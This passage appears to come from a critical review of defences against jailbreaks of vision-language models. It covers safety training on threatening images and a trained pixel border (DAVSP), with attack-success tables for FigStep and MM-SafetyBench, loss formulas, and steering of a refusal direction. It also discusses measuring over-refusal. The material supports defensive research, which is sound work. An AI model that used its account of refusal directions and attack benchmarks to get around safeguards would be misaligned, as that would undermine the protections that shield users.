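| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.40 → 14.20 | 62.26 → 24.64 | 65.47 → 32.45 | 68.71 → 23.76 | 1.82 | 12.65 |

Attack success fell by roughly 60% or more in every model, about as much as with VLGuard. With only 60 training images, attack success on FigStep also fell from 37.0% to 7.2% in Gemma 3 and from 49.8% to 17.6% in Llama 3.2 Vision. Qwen2.5-VL lost less than half a point on two broad tests of general ability.

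The claim that the method reduces over-refusal holds only in comparison with other defences. Yang and colleagues give no refusal rate for the original models, so the training may have increased over-refusal slightly. The harmless questions came from MM-Vet, a benchmark of general visual skills with 218 items, so rates of 2% to 3% mean only a few refusals. Few of these questions test whether a model wrongly refuses a safe image that looks threatening.

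More fundamentally, the experiments don't establish that the threatening pictures caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is the same training with ordinary pictures. Training on thousands of descriptions could by itself lower attack success by making a model describe a harmful image instead of carrying out the request. The good scores on general tests count somewhat against this explanation, because a model that only described images would do badly on them.

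The teacher's wording is another possible cause. GPT-4o-mini wrote its answers from each image's text prompt, without seeing the image. The researchers told it to avoid judgements and filtered out biased questions, but a factual description of a dark room with red warning signs still contains words associated with danger. With the encoder frozen, all learning came from predicting the words in these answers.

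Four teacher models each supplied a 60-image training set for Qwen2.5-VL. Attack success on FigStep fell from 35.6% to 12.0% with GPT-4o-mini as the teacher, but only to 22.2% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 22.8% with GPT-5 and 28.8% with Gemini-3-pro. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GPT-4o-mini's short, concrete image prompts, which produced more consistently threatening pictures. But each teacher wrote both the image prompts and the answers, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Training on one teacher's pictures paired with another's answers could separate them.

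Two further experiments leave open how much the pictures contribute to safety training. Training on 50 images in any one of 12 visual styles gave nearly the same attack success rate, between 11.2% and 13.7%. The researchers conclude that what the pictures depict matters more than how they look, but the result fits equally well with the pictures mattering little and the text producing most of the effect. They also report that training on threatening images worked better than training on text-only safety data or a mixture of both. Since the text-only data had different content, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. Keeping the same answers but replacing every picture with a blank one would be a closer test.

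The differences between benchmarks are also better explained by a general change in the language model than by better recognition of harmful scenes. Attack success fell most, by about 80%, on FigStep, where the harm is in typed words rather than in a scene such as a dark laboratory.

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Qwen2.5-VL's language model. They searched for features that became more active after training, then tested whether changing them affected attack success. Adding the strongest feature to the original model lowered success by 18 points, and removing it from the trained model raised success by 14. The words most closely associated with it include "warning", "caution" and "refuse". This is good evidence that the feature influences refusal, although the researchers picked it for its large effect and report no comparison with random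 features. Because the feature is in the language model, it doesn't show whether the encoder has a feature for harm.

### A trained border around the image

A model can also become safer without any change to its weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DAVSP*, shrink each image and surround it with a border of trained pixels. If $\delta$ holds the trained pixels and the mask $m$ is 1 in the border and 0 elsewhere, the encoder receives

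$$T(x) = m \odot \delta + \mathrm{Resize}(x).$$

The border is 30 pixels wide. In an input of 336 × 336 pixels, the picture would shrink to 276 × 276 and cover about 67% of the area. The encoder's weights stay the same, but its output changes because attention lets vectors for the picture take in information from the border.

To train the border, the researchers first computed a harmfulness direction $\hat d$ in a middle layer of the language model, at the last token of the input, from 470 harmful VLGuard requests that the model already refused and 470 harmless ones. For an input with activations $h$, let $s = h \cdot \hat d$ be its position along this direction, and let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average positions of the harmful and harmless groups. The loss is

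$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\max(0,\ \mu_+ - s) & \text{for harmful inputs}\\ \max(0,\ s - \mu_-) & \text{for harmless inputs.}\end{cases}$$

If $\mu_+$, the average for harmful inputs the model already refused, is 5, a harmful input at 3 has a loss of 2, while one at 6 has a loss of 0. Training thus pushes harmful inputs up to that average but no further. A second term, with a weight of 0.1, rewards the desired wording of the response.

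The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a safe response, and its first three numeric columns cover MM-SafetyBench. Zhang and colleagues always combined the border with a written safety prompt, so the border's own contribution is the difference between the second and third rows for each model.

| Model | Defence | Picture and typed words | Picture only | Typed words only | FigStep |
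|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 65.54 | 86.42 | 65.47 | 43.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Safety prompt | 81.96 | 93.99 | 94.39 | 44.20 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Safety prompt and border | 98.72 | 98.45 | 99.80 | 84.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 62.77 | 88.11 | 81.69 | 73.60 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Safety prompt | 96.42 | 98.92 | 99.19 | 96.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Safety prompt and border | 99.12 | 99.53 | 99.86 | 99.20 |

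The border added 40 points for LLaVA-1.5-13B on FigStep. In Qwen2-VL, almost all of the improvement came from the safety prompt. The border also transferred poorly between models, though the researchers assessed its transfer more positively. A border trained on LLaVA-1.5-13B and applied to three other models improved on the safety prompt by at most three points on FigStep.

Without supervision of the activations, a border trained only to produce the desired responses reached 67.0% on FigStep, 17 points below the full method. The loss of general ability came mostly from the safety prompt, which lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's MME score from 1,818 to 1,538. With the border added, the score was 1,602.

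Zhang and colleagues also moved activations along the direction without a border. Moving them up raised the rate of safe responses on FigStep from 43.0% to 70.4%, and moving them down lowered it to 38.6%. The direction affects refusal, but it may represent refusal more than harm, because the model refused every harmful request used to compute it. The researchers didn't test random directions or measure how the same changes affected harmless requests.

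The border is identical for every image, so any difference in how the model treats harmful and harmless inputs must come from the picture or the request. All the harmful training inputs came from MM-SafetyBench and all the harmless ones from MM-Vet, so training could have tuned the border to make the model more cautious about requests in MM-SafetyBench's style. Pairing MM-SafetyBench's standard requests with pictures of harmless activities would show whether the model refuses because of the picture.
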